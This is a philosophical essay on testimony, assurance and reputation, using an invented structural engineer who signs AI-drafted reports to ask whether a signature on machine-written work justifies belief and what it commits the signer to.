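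The person who extends the invitation can also misuse it, even without lying. In later work, Hinchman argues that the norm governing assurance forbids a kind of bullshit rather than lying as such. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who gave the word its technical sense, held that the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are" (quoted in Reitsma, 2025, *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*). Unlike liars, who must think they know the truth in order to hide it, bullshitters need have no opinion about it.

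Hinchman extends the idea to speakers who are indifferent to what the hearer needs. People can reasonably stop inquiring with less evidence when less depends on the answer. In Nickel's example, Serena assures Henrik that some leftovers are still edible. If Henrik has just recovered from food poisoning, he may need better grounds than Serena would want for herself. By assuring him, she claims to have met his standard as well as her own.

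This is why the norm can't just forbid saying what one doesn't believe. Hinchman argues in *Assertion and Testimony* that a speaker can sincerely assert something without judging it to be true. An unusually cautious engineer might never feel sure about any old roof, yet know that the evidence for this one is ample for a client who wants to store boxes under it, and so can sincerely tell the client that the roof will do. A more relaxed engineer who believes the roof is sound, but has never considered whether the evidence is good enough for a family with children, may violate the norm while saying what they think.

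If an engineer signs reports without reading them and 95 per cent of the drafts are sound, the engineer would be right to think each one probably true, so signing is not a lie about the beams. But where a seal means that the engineer performed or directly supervised the work, as in Texas, sealing an unread report can be a false statement about what the engineer did.

Even where no rule defines the seal so precisely, signing a report without reading it fits Frankfurt's description of bullshit, because the engineer would have signed whatever it contained. On Kotzee's account in *Bullshit Assertion*, bullshit misrepresents the speaker's attitude to a claim rather than the facts, and it includes hasty and sloppy work. The signature fits this account too, since the seal suggests a considered opinion that the engineer never formed. Easwaran (2023) extends Frankfurt's account to acts other than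 statements, so it matters little whether sealing a drawing counts as making a statement.

The three-minute engineer is harder to classify. This engineer found and corrected 100 seriously flawed reports in the year, so is not wholly indifferent. By Hinchman's standard, the classification depends on the reader. A developer deciding which of ten old warehouses to survey properly could reasonably act on a report with a 4.5 per cent chance of a serious error, but a family about to sleep under the roof could not. An engineer who signs 80 reports a working day is unlikely to know which kind of reader each one has, so can't tailor the assurance to either.

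### Whether the engineer's word adds anything

Jennifer Lackey poses a dilemma for the assurance view. If a speaker is unreliable, their assurance doesn't support the hearer's belief, because it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. If the speaker is reliable, the reliability is what supports the belief, and the assurance matters only as evidence of that reliability.

Suppose an engineer checks a report, corrects the errors they find, and then either signs it or leaves it unsigned on the client's desk.

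| Chance of a serious error | Engineer gives their word | Engineer does not |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour check | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Three-minute check | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The risk depends entirely on the check. A client who finds the unsigned report might not know that anyone had checked it. In that case, a signature would be useful because the client could learn from it that the report had been checked, as we would expect on the evidential account.

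*The Assurance View of Testimony* (Schmitt, 2010) sets out Moran's two-stage reply in detail. First, an assurance is enough to give the hearer some reason to believe the claim. Whether that reason is a good one then depends on background conditions, such as whether the speaker is sincere, knowledgeable and properly careful. Moran accepts that these conditions may be matters of evidence, but argues that they have nothing to apply to until the speaker has made an assertion.

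A report template illustrates Moran's point. A highly reliable engineer might type "The roof beams are adequate" into a template for future reports. The engineer's reliability is no reason to believe that sentence about any particular roof, because the engineer has not yet made the claim about one. Once the engineer signs a report on the family's house, the sentence becomes a claim about their beams, and the engineer's competence becomes a reason to believe it.

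On this account, the signature marks the claims that the engineer stands behind. It is less clear that readers need an assurance to have a reason to believe those claims. On rival views that Schmitt describes, a reliable speaker's plain assertion is enough. Moran's reply also leaves a careless engineer's readers with a reason that may be no good at all, and it is odd to count that as support for a belief. Schmitt objects that the reason might be practical instead. Someone who accepts an invitation to trust has some reason to follow through, just as someone who accepts a dinner invitation has some reason to turn up, but neither reason bears on whether a claim is true.

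Schmitt also finds that assuring differs from promising in ways that weaken Moran's comparison. A thoughtless promise to weed a garden still binds the person who made it and gives the other person a good reason to rely on it. But on Moran's own account, a thoughtless assurance that it rained in Portland gives no good reason to believe that it did. Similarly, a half-hearted promise commits a person as firmly as an emphatic one, whereas a confident assurance is normally a better reason for belief than a hesitant one.

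Signing a report, like making a promise, gives the reader a right to complain if the report is wrong. An engineer who signs after three minutes of review is as answerable as one who signs after an hour, but the reader has much less reason to believe the first engineer's report. Signing doesn't make the beams any more likely to be strong enough, just as assuring someone that it will be sunny doesn't make sun more likely.

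Hinchman's emphasis on the hearer's needs suggests a better answer to Lackey. Nickel imagines that Henrik has a device that accurately reads Serena's beliefs from her brain waves, and he learns from it that she thinks the leftovers are edible. He might still be unsure whether to eat them, because the device doesn't show whether her standards are strict enough for him. Her assurance does, if she has taken his situation into account. Similarly, a client who could read an engineer's mind might learn only that the engineer thinks a floor is fine, when the client needs to know whether it is fine for a library. An evidentialist can still describe the engineer's assurance as evidence that the floor meets the client's standard. But the client gets that evidence only because the engineer took on the job of meeting the client's needs, and a three-minute check leaves no time for this part of signing.

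Having to give an assurance may also make the engineer more reliable. Nickel points out that speakers who know others will hold them to account try to say only what they can justify. The columns of the table would then differ, since an engineer who had to sign might check more carefully. This would be a reason to value signatures, but it would not show that assurances are something other than evidence, because a reader who reasons this way is using the signature to predict how the engineer will behave.

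### When the engineer takes it back

Vermaire also argues against the assurance view with a case in which someone withdraws an assurance. Zane, an environmental scientist, tells a newspaper that pollution from the Kemco paint factory was the main cause of a mass death of trout. Some years later, while applying for a well-paid job at Kemco, Zane publicly retracts the statement without denying it or giving a reason. Athavi, a former colleague, believed the statement and knows why Zane has retracted it. Zane is no longer answerable for the claim, but Athavi has as much reason to believe it as before.

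An engineer might likewise withdraw a signature because a client hasn't paid the bill. If the engineer spent an hour on the report, the chance of a serious error is still 0.5 per cent. A reader who knows all this can no longer hold the engineer to the report, but can still believe it.

Vermaire thinks it would be ad hoc for an assurance theorist to reply that the reader's belief now rests on evidence instead of an assurance, since the belief still rests on the same testimony and is just as well supported. The objection is decisive against the view that a belief based on testimony is justified only because somebody is currently answerable for its truth. Vermaire attributes this view to Ross and Moran, while admitting that neither states it outright. A weaker version of the assurance view survives. It holds that the engineer must have stood behind the report at some point for readers to gain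 a reason to believe it, but need not do so for ever.

### Whether sincerity shows commitment

Moran can't rely on a signer's sincerity in the usual sense of saying what one believes. People are often confused or deceived about their own beliefs, and Moran thinks a different kind of sincerity matters to hearers. According to Graham, a speaker is sincere in this other sense if they have the justification they present themselves as having. The engineer who follows a sound procedure has that justification, even if they privately think the design code is nonsense. Readers would be worse off with an engineer who believed every word of a report but had no good reasons for any of it.

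Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, doubts that hearers can learn even this much from a speaker's sincerity. On her reading, Moran requires two things of a sincere speaker. The assertion must give the hearer access to what the speaker takes responsibility for, and the speaker must not consciously hold back what they believe. People who speak spontaneously may meet the second requirement without having thought about responsibility at all. They mean no harm and hide nothing, but might be surprised that anyone expected them to defend what they said. Putriningrum concludes that a sincere speaker's assurance may be thin, and that it is weak support for a belief without other information about the speaker.

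Formal signing is supposed to prevent this by prompting people to take care, but someone who signs 80 times a day soon does it out of habit. An engineer working through a queue of reports on a screen might click "sign" in good faith without thinking that they may have to defend that report to the people who live under the roof. Their sincerity would show as little about their commitment as it does in Putriningrum's conversations.

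Readers can also mistake what a signer is committing to. *Understanding that We're Getting Told* proposes amending Moran's view to allow that listeners use evidence to interpret what a speaker takes responsibility for, even if the telling itself is not evidence. This applies strongly to signatures. Someone who takes a notary's stamp on a deed as an assurance that the deed is accurate has misunderstood what the notary did, even if the notary was sincere.

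### The later buyer

Suppose a homeowner commissions a structural survey from the one-hour engineer, who addresses the report to the homeowner by name. Four years later the homeowner sells the house and gives the report to the buyer, who relies on it. The engineer has never heard of the buyer. Has the buyer received an assurance, or only evidence that the engineer gave one to somebody else?

Philosophers discuss the same problem using eavesdroppers. If you overhear one colleague telling another about a speeding ticket, you can reasonably believe it, though nobody told you. Benjamin McMyler, another assurance theorist, thinks that only the person a speaker addresses can receive the assurance. Nickel explains the position by comparing assurances to promises. Just as someone who overhears a promise can't demand that the speaker keep it, someone who overhears an assurance can't claim the speaker's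 authority for their own belief, though they may treat the assurance as evidence. On this view, the buyer, like the eavesdropper, has only evidence.

But the homeowner and the buyer are relying on the same check of the same beams, so the chance of a serious error is 0.5 per cent for both as long as nobody has altered the house. If being named on the report gives the homeowner a better reason to believe it, the improvement has nothing to do with whether the report is true. Vermaire does not think eavesdroppers refute the assurance view, since its supporters could limit it to people the speaker addresses and explain overheard claims another way. That would be a large concession for professional signatures, because so many people read signed work long after the signer has finished with it.

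Moran's own position is more plausible. Graham argues that in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran gives the addressee and the overhearer the same reason to believe the claim, but gives only the addressee a right to complain. Many philosophers instead read the paper as restricting the reason to the addressee. Graham compares Moran's position to a speed limit. Only the police can enforce it, but it gives every driver a reason to expect that most cars won't go much faster. In the same way, even though the buyer has no right to complain, they can reason that the engineer was answerable to the homeowner and so probably had good grounds for the report.

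The buyer may still have a complaint. Lawlor thinks that bystanders have the same right to challenge a speaker as the people addressed. Some empirical evidence suggests that most people disagree, but Nickel (2013), in *Testimonial entitlement, norms of assertion, and privacy*, offers an explanation that has nothing to do with reasons for belief, which is that demanding that strangers justify a private conversation invades their privacy. If that is why eavesdroppers can't complain, the buyer is in a stronger position, because the buyer got the report openly from its owner.

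The engineer may also have been addressing the buyer all along. Hinchman allows that someone can tell things to a group of people they don't know, such as the readers of a journal. The Texas seal is likewise meant for "the user" of the work, whoever that is. A buyer who uses sealed drawings is arguably one of the people to whom the engineer gave their word. A letter that names one client and says that nobody else may rely on it is different, and there the buyer has at most Moran's overheard reason. (Whether the buyer could sue is a separate question, which the courts answer in their own way.)

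### Giving one's word 20,000 times a year

The three-minute engineer gives, or appears to give, 20,000 assurances a year. Austin's distinction between two ways a speech act can go wrong, which Hinchman applies to telling, helps identify the problem. An act misfires if the speaker doesn't manage to perform it, for instance because the hearer doesn't understand what the speaker is trying to do. It is an abuse if the speaker does perform it but one of the parties fails to do their part.

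Someone who signs in bulk can still give their word. Moran requires an assurance to be free and conscious, but does not require much deliberation. Lawlor describes a tennis player, Sabine, who blurts out "you are so competitive!" to a friend. Moran counts such outbursts as tellings, unlike words muttered in sleep or caused by electrical stimulation of the brain. If Sabine is answerable for a remark she never planned, an engineer who deliberately clicks "sign" is answerable for a report. The engineer could even sign a hundred reports with one click, much as someone can vouch for everything in a box of documents at once. A script that signs whatever arrives overnight is more doubtful, because the engineer chose to run it but never consciously took responsibility for any of those reports. Running it is closer to offering a manufacturer's standing guarantee than to telling a family that their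 roof is safe.

Sincerity is a more serious problem, but knowing that some reports are almost certainly wrong does not by itself make an assurance insincere. The three-minute engineer can be practically certain that some of the year's reports contain serious errors, and the careful engineer is in a similar position. If the careful engineer signs 1,000 reports, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a serious error, the chance of signing no bad reports all year is below 1 per cent. If knowing this made it insincere to give one's word for each report, nobody with a long career could do so sincerely.

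If asked about a particular report, the careful engineer could explain how the loads reach the foundations and why the beams can bear them. The hasty one could say only that the software is usually right and that nothing looked wrong at a glance, which they would say about every other report in the pile. In Moran's sense of sincerity, an engineer who signs on that basis lacks the justification they claim by signing. Some such engineers know this. Others honestly think three minutes is enough, so they are sincere in the ordinary sense but careless.

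Readers keep their right to complain in either case. For Hinchman, a speaker who can't give a reason when challenged has misled the hearer, even if the claim is true. If all 20,000 readers took the signature to mean that the engineer had good grounds for the report, they all have a grievance, although only 900 of them have a report with a serious error. On the evidential account, the other 19,100 have at most been too confident about something true.

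Taking responsibility also means being available to explain one's reasons. If an engineer had 20,000 readers a year and one in a hundred asked for an explanation that took an hour, answering them would use 200 of the engineer's 1,000 working hours that year. If every reader asked, answering would take 20 years. By signing, the engineer offers to answer every reader, but can sign at this rate only because hardly any of them ask.

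The act itself might start to misfire once readers find out. Lawlor suggests that telling is a joint action, in which the speaker proposes to give the hearer a reason and a reasonable audience must be able to accept the proposal. In one of her examples, Ingrid stands on a soapbox and tells a passer-by, Augie, that he is one of the saved. He understands her and walks on, and Lawlor thinks he has gained no reason to believe it. If people in a town came to regard engineers' seals in the same way, an engineer who sealed a report there would no longer be giving anyone their word. Even the engineer who spends an hour on each report would have to find another way to tell readers that the roof is safe.

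## Whether a person can vouch for what a machine wrote

When a junior engineer drafts a report on a building's beams and a senior engineer signs it, the client can question both of them. If an AI system wrote the draft, the client can question only the signer, who may know no more about the beams than the draft contains. Signing such a draft means vouching for it, or taking responsibility for claims that someone or something else produced. Philosophers disagree about whether machine output needs a person to vouch for it, and about what entitles anyone to do so.

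### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's output can't justify anyone's belief until a person accepts responsibility for it. They start from the view, shared by most writers on AI ethics, that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. Their own explanation is that we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine them feeling remorse or suffering punishment, and that we recognise such feelings in faces and bodies, so nobody could tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. Sparrow and Flenady expect many philosophers to reject this explanation, but the rest of their argument depends only on the conclusion that machines aren't responsible.

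The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that asserting something is an action, and that people answer for their assertions as they do for their other actions. Someone who asserts that an object is made entirely of copper is also committed to the claims that it conducts electricity and that it is not aluminium. They also take on a duty to defend the assertion with reasons and to act as if it were true. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't try to grab a favourite toy and flee. The child has said the right words without understanding what they commit a speaker to.

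If asserting something means becoming answerable for it, and machines can't answer for anything, then machines can't assert, and the sentence "The roof beams are adequate" in an AI draft is not testimony, however good the software is. Sparrow and Flenady call this the testimony gap, after the "responsibility gap", an older term for cases in which a machine does harm and no person seems answerable. They think people have overlooked the testimony gap because somebody has nearly always vouched for the machine. A driver who trusts a fuel gauge, for example, is trusting the people who made and tested it.

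### Brandom's parrot

Brandom illustrates the difference between a response and an assertion with a parrot that has learned to squawk "Rawk! That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is never wrong, someone who hears the squawk from the next room can reasonably conclude that something red is in front of it, just as they could from a light sensor. But the parrot has no idea that red things are coloured, or that a thing that is red all over can't also be green. Brandom thinks a person's report that something is red is "usable as a premise in our own inferences". With the parrot, the hearer can use only the fact that it squawks when it sees something red.

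Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs are like the squawks of a parrot that says something is red. The comparison may seem unfair, since language models can work out a great deal from that claim. Sparrow and Flenady reply that ChatGPT can't stop at a red light, and that nobody could hold it responsible for failing to. The first point is weak because, as they note, driverless cars are already on the roads, so their argument has to rest on the point about responsibility.

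*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also applies Brandom's ideas to language models and reaches a similar conclusion. On its account, the models "generate candidate moves in the inferential game" and people decide what standing those moves have. An unsigned AI draft is one such candidate move.

The parrot also shows that Sparrow and Flenady overstate their conclusion. They write that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" without a human voucher, yet they accept that the squawk is good evidence of something red. These claims are consistent only if "worthless" means worthless as testimony. A reader who knows that 95 per cent of a system's drafts are sound has a strong reason to think that any one of them is sound, even if nobody vouches for it, though nobody has yet judged that this particular roof is safe.

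### "The machine said so"

According to Sparrow and Flenady, vouching for an output turns it into a commitment that the person may have to answer for and that others can rely on. Suppose an engineer vouches for a machine's finding that a beam is adequate, and the beam later sags. When the family asks why the report called it adequate, the engineer replies that the finding came from the machine.

Sparrow and Flenady explain what is wrong with this answer with a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell. A justification is a reason to think a claim is true, whereas an exculpation, or excuse, is a reason not to blame the person who made it. "The machine said so" is only an excuse. The engineer could turn it into a justification by giving reasons to trust the machine, such as records showing that its results matched independent calculations for several hundred similar roofs.

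An engineer who relied on a junior colleague's calculations might say "my colleague told me so", which is also an excuse. But the family could then ask the colleague, who would have to give reasons. If an AI wrote the draft, the family has no one else to ask after the engineer.

A machine's output is worthless as testimony unless somebody vouches for it, but that person may be unable to verify it, because nobody can trace how the output depends on the training data, or because people tend to use AI for questions they can't answer themselves. (Readers may also unfairly blame someone who never agreed to vouch for the output, which is a separate problem.) The invented engineer could verify any one of the 20,000 reports in an hour, but doesn't have time to verify them all. It makes little difference to a family whether the engineer lacked the ability or the time to check the report on their roof.

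Adding a person to the process doesn't always help. Sparrow and Flenady mention critics of autonomous weapons who argue that AI systems that only list targets are no less troubling if soldiers routinely attack whatever is on the list. An engineer who signs whatever is in the queue adds just as little judgement.

### What entitles an engineer to vouch

Sparrow and Flenady's answer to the dilemma is that a community decides, over time, who may vouch for which machines. They compare this to the common law, in which a judge has to justify any departure from earlier decisions, and later judges may revoke the ruling. Someone who vouches for a machine usually needs a way to tell whether it is working properly, and the right standing in the community, which might come from membership of a professional association or a track record of sound judgement. It may be enough that someone whose peers respect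 their judgement has watched the machine perform reliably for a long time, even if they can't explain its inner workings.

This fits the licensed professions well and explains why an engineer can vouch for structural software but a passer-by holding the same printout can't. Sparrow and Flenady admit that it is somewhat circular, since people earn standing partly through the judgement of others who already have it. They also think the gap can only be "plastered over", because a community may always discover that it was irresponsible to rely on a machine.

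Engineers learn about the software's record mainly through their own checks, so those who miss bad drafts will underestimate how often it produces them. In the invented example, 5 per cent of drafts are bad. The engineer who spends an hour on each report finds 45 bad drafts among 1,000, and would estimate 4.5 per cent. The engineer who spends three minutes on each finds 100 among 20,000, and would estimate 0.5 per cent. Peers who judged the two by experience would trust the second engineer, who has checked twenty times as many reports but has the less accurate estimate.

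The hasty engineer could find out by choosing 200 drafts at random and spending an hour on each. The engineer would find about nine serious errors, rather than the one expected at an error rate of 0.5 per cent. The check would take a fifth of the year's review time.

Social norms can go wrong too. A profession under commercial pressure might come to regard three minutes as a normal check. Its members would then seem entitled to vouch on that basis, although their readers would still face a 4.5 per cent risk of a serious error. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the wider community can withdraw the entitlement. They think the people who may rely on an AI system must be able to assess how others use it. Their example is predictive policing, the use of machine learning to decide where police look for crime. If it leads to more arrests in a minority community that the police already target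 heavily, experts can't settle whether the police should act on the system just by showing that it works "reliably". By the same reasoning, the people who live under the roofs should have some say in what an engineer's seal on AI work has to mean.

### Whether the engineer asserts through the machine

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar conclusion about machines without relying on moral responsibility. They argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Language models trained only to predict text do not meet the first requirement. Models with further training in correctness may meet it, but the agents they deal with cannot sanction them.

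*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out the three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn place on sanctions. Other people must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People do track how reliable chatbots are, and developers train some models on human ratings, so some chatbots may meet the first two conditions. Butlin and Viebahn think that the third fails because current systems have no interests to damage. They imagine a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer recalibrates itself. It responds to its users' judgement of its accuracy, but it would be strange to say that they had punished it.

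Butlin and Viebahn also consider whether AI text could be a proxy assertion, in which a person asserts something through someone or something else. Nickel, who first proposed treating machine speech this way, compares it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour. The father is responsible for what she says there. Williams and Bayne object that in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, nobody is obviously responsible in the way the father is. This objection doesn't apply to signed work, because the signature names that person.

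Their other objection, taken from Butlin and Viebahn, is more serious. A proxy who only reads out a script isn't asserting anything. But a proxy who is free to interpret the views of the person they represent makes their own assertions about what that person thinks, and so needs all the abilities that machines seem to lack.

An AI draft doesn't fit either description well. Before his daughter leaves the house, the father knows that he wants flour, but the engineer usually has no opinion about the roof until the draft arrives, so the draft can't be expressing the engineer's opinion. The engineer adopts the claims afterwards, much as a minister adopts a speech that an aide has written. But an engineer who signs a report unread, unlike a minister who has read the speech, may not know what they have asserted.

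Williams and Bayne's closest case is a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses all of them. The department is answerable for every fine, even if no officer judged that any of the drivers broke the law. A professional who signs 20,000 reports because they trust the software is giving a similar blanket endorsement.

Williams and Bayne instead place chatbots somewhere between asserting and not asserting. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day is doing something like asserting, which they call proto-assertion. Chatbots similarly have some of the features of speakers, since they can defend a claim, explain it and withdraw it. Cappelen and Dever go further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) and suggest widening the idea of assertion to fit machines. Either view might change what we call an AI draft, but the family would still have no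 one new to hold to account. A chatbot's explanation of how it sized a beam might help the engineer check the report, but the chatbot would lose nothing if the explanation were wrong.

### AI testimony as a separate category

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, thinks that existing theories define testimony too narrowly. They assume that anyone who testifies has intentions, is open to moral and rational assessment, and can be trusted in the full sense, in which trust can be betrayed. Freiman agrees that machines meet none of these conditions, but points out that people still learn from the sentences machines produce. Theories about instruments don't cover this properly either, because they deal with signs and readings, not sentences.

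Freiman therefore proposes a separate category of AI-testimony, with three conditions:

1. The output states a proposition, or lets the hearer infer one.
2. An AI system generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
3. The hearer experiences it in much the same way as they would a person's testimony.

The hearer gains knowledge only if the proposition is also true. A recorded announcement at a railway station fails the second condition, and so does a text from your brother that your phone reads aloud. Freiman assigns responsibility for the truth of AI-testimony to the "many hands" behind the system, such as its developers and the companies that run it, but leaves open how they should divide it.

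By this definition, a draft is AI-testimony to the engineer who reads it. It stops being AI-testimony once the engineer has checked, signed and sent it, because a person is then directly involved. If a script seals and sends the report overnight, the family arguably receives AI-testimony that looks exactly like an engineer's testimony.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that we already treat AI statements about facts as testimony. We verify them, look for corroboration and trust them more on some subjects than others, as we do with people. This may be accurate, but it doesn't show that we do it well. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) argues that chatbots present a new challenge for the strategies we use to judge more familiar sources.

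*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that an AI draft does not pass on the testimony of the engineers whose writing the model learned from, because a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". Those engineers stood behind claims about other roofs, and none of them has said anything about the roof in the draft.

### Whether signing can make it the engineer's testimony

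*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against passing on AI text as one's own, mainly because readers care about the thinking behind the words. People who assert something stake some of their reputation on it and open themselves to questions, whereas a sentence from a language model is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". The essay adds that even if language models turn out to have minds, their text is still not the testimony of the person who publishes it. Sparrow and Flenady would disagree, because they think a person can take on a machine's claim by vouching for it.

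The essay poses a dilemma for anyone who shares AI text. If the text contains something surprising that they haven't investigated, they don't know whether it is right and shouldn't post it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it.

This argument is persuasive about essays and forum posts, whose readers want to know what the author thinks. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes a related argument from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that an expert's authorship of a text is itself evidence that its view is worth thinking about. But the family hopes for an unsurprising conclusion, that the beams are adequate, and doesn't need the report to be interesting. After an hour's check, that conclusion is just as useful if a machine wrote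 it.

The essay's requirement that authors stay open to questions applies to engineers too. An engineer who signed without checking the work would have to go back to the software for the answers.

### Whether a reliable instrument needs a voucher

Reliabilists have a simpler reply to Sparrow and Flenady, which is that a dependable instrument doesn't need anyone to vouch for it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning its outputs are true most of the time. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the same test to each task separately, so software that is reliable for steel frames might not be for timber roofs. On this view, nobody needs to see inside the algorithm. Durán compares the algorithm to a microscope, which we trust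 because its makers relied on the laws of optics, its users know how to observe, and other scientists can accept or reject what those users report.

Sparrow and Flenady would say that all these people have already vouched for the microscope. But someone who finds an unlabelled thermometer can test it in melting ice and boiling water and then rely on it without taking anyone's word. This counts against the claim that every machine needs someone to vouch for it. The family can't test structural software this way, so they have to rely on someone who has tested it. The reliabilists are right about what makes the software's output likely to be true, but most readers will learn that it is reliable only from other people.

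Durán also warns against treating accuracy as proof of reliability. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from their faces. The network was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which seemed to show that the original network had found a real pattern. Durán replies that no level of accuracy would justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their face, and that developers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

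A company selling drafting software could make a similar mistake by boasting that engineers sign 99.5 per cent of its drafts unchanged. That figure would measure how readily engineers sign, not how often the software is right. The three-minute engineer signs 99.5 per cent of drafts unchanged, although 5 per cent of them contain a serious error.

Even an accurate error rate is weak evidence about any one report. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, points out that reliability is relative to a reference class, the group of cases on which it was measured. Software that is right about 95 per cent of all roofs might be right about 99 per cent of new ones and only 70 per cent of old timber ones. The average would then overstate how reliable the software is for a family with an old timber roof. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) also distinguishes a model's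 general accuracy from the support for a particular recommendation. It proposes testing the model's behaviour to judge how far to rely on that recommendation when nobody can look up the right answer.

Pritchard (2026) objects more broadly, arguing in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that generative AI is an unsafe source of information, so trusting it is not a way to gain knowledge. Philosophers call a belief safe if it could not easily have been false. A belief based on a correct draft might be unsafe if a slightly different prompt would have produced an incorrect draft. If Pritchard is right, a family that trusts an unchecked draft doesn't know that the roof is sound, even if it is.

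### Three things a signature on AI work may mean

Jülich argues that having grounds for a claim and being responsible for it are separate. A certificate that sets out the grounds doesn't make anyone responsible, and "accepting responsibility, in turn, does not provide the grounds". An engineer who signs an AI draft may be offering grounds, responsibility or both. The signature might offer grounds of two kinds, "I checked this" or "this system is usually right", and it might also mean "hold me responsible".

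| What the engineer means | Chance of a serious error | What the reader can ask the engineer for |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked this" (for an hour) | 0.5% | Reasons why these beams are adequate |
| "I checked this" (for three minutes) | 4.5% | An account of what a quick look covered |
| "This system is usually right" | 5% | Records of the software's results on similar roofs |
| "Hold me responsible" (without a check) | 5% | An answer if the roof fails |

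An engineer who says "I checked this" is making a claim about a particular report. The reader is entitled to believe that the report is safer than the draft was, but how much safer depends on the share of errors the check catches. The reader can't judge that share unless the engineer says what the check involved.

"This system is usually right" is a claim about the software. It justifies believing that the report is probably sound, provided somebody has measured the error rate properly and the roof is of a kind the software handles well. The engineer could say this once for all 20,000 reports, without sealing each one.

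"Hold me responsible" entitles the reader to believe that somebody will have to answer for the report, but by itself it gives no information about the beams. The reader might reason that nobody would accept responsibility for so many roofs without good grounds, but this is a guess about the engineer's motives, and it is weak if the penalty for being wrong is small. The other two messages don't imply this one. A laboratory can publish the software's error rate without answering for any building, and an engineer can check a neighbour's roof as a favour and refuse responsibility for it.

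An engineer who carefully reviews a machine-written document can honestly sign to say that they checked it, stake their reputation on it and accept liability for it. After a three-minute review, the engineer can still honestly do the last two, but can say "I checked this" only in a much weaker sense than most readers would assume.

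## The signature as a stake of reputation

A reader who treats an engineer's signature as a stake of reputation doesn't have to understand the beams or question the engineer, but does have to consider whether the engineer could profit from signing carelessly.

### Paying a signer enough to stay honest

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) give the standard account of how reputation keeps sellers honest. To isolate the effect of reputation, they assume that no court enforces promises and that sellers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers can't judge quality before they pay. But if a seller cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period and stops buying from that seller.

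In a perfectly competitive market, the price of good work just covers its cost, so an honest seller has no future profit to lose. Passing off poor work as good brings an immediate gain, and Klein and Leffler conclude that sellers will always cheat at that price. Buyers who expect this will pay only for the lowest quality. Sellers do good work only if the price gives them a continuing profit that is worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating.

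Klein and Leffler find an early form of the idea in Adam Smith, who wrote that wages vary with "the small or great trust which must be reposed in the workman" and mentioned physicians and lawyers. A fee that seems too high for an hour's checking may give the signer a reason to check properly.

In 1983 the economist Carl Shapiro explained the extra profit as a return on investment. New sellers have to offer good work cheaply until buyers learn that it is good, and the higher price they charge later repays them. Shapiro also showed that a minimum quality standard makes it easier to keep sellers honest, because they save less by cheating if they still have to meet it. If a licensing board required engineers to spend at least half an hour on each report, an engineer who skimped on an hour's check could save only half an hour.

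The argument holds only if buyers know who did the work. If they don't, every seller loses a little business after a bad report, and the one responsible loses hardly more than the rest. Klein and Leffler also assume that a disgraced seller can't start again under a new name. Professional signatures fit both assumptions fairly well, since a seal identifies one licensed person.

### When checking pays

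Suppose a signer signs N reports a year. Checking each one costs c, and the margin m is the profit per report after all costs, including the check. The discount factor δ is today's value of a dollar due next year. P is the probability that, if the signer skips a year's checks, readers discover it by the end of the year and all leave.

Skipping the checks for a year saves N × c. If readers find out, the signer loses a profit of N × m in every later year. Checking therefore pays if

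N × c ≤ P × N × m × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …)

The sum in brackets equals δ/(1−δ), and N appears on both sides, so the condition simplifies to

c ≤ P × δ/(1−δ) × m

Suppose the invented engineer charges $120 a report and an hour's check costs $100 of the engineer's time, leaving a margin of $20. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, δ/(1−δ) is 20, so the future margins at stake are worth 20 × $20, or $400, for each report signed in a year. Skipping the check saves $100, so the engineer does better by checking if the chance of discovery is at least 25 per cent.

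The number of reports does not affect this threshold. A firm of twenty such engineers could sign 20,000 reports a year and check each for an hour. Skipping the checks would save the firm twenty times as much as it would save one engineer, but it would also put twenty times as much future profit at risk.

Volume can even strengthen the bond by raising P. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers share information mainly with family and friends, a large seller has less to gain by cheating, because those people are more likely to have used the same seller. Signing more reports also creates more failures that could expose the signer. Suppose one bad report in 1,000 comes to light within the year, perhaps because a ceiling cracks. An engineer who signs 1,000 drafts unread passes 50 bad ones and has about a 5 per cent chance of being found out, while a firm that signs 20,000 unread passes 1,000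 bad ones and has about a 63 per cent chance.

### What weakens the bond

AI drafting can shrink the margin. If anyone can produce a plausible report in minutes, competitors may cut their fees, but an hour of an engineer's time still costs $100. If the margin falls to $10, checking pays only when the chance of discovery is at least 50 per cent. If the margin falls below $5, skipping the check is more profitable even when discovery is certain.

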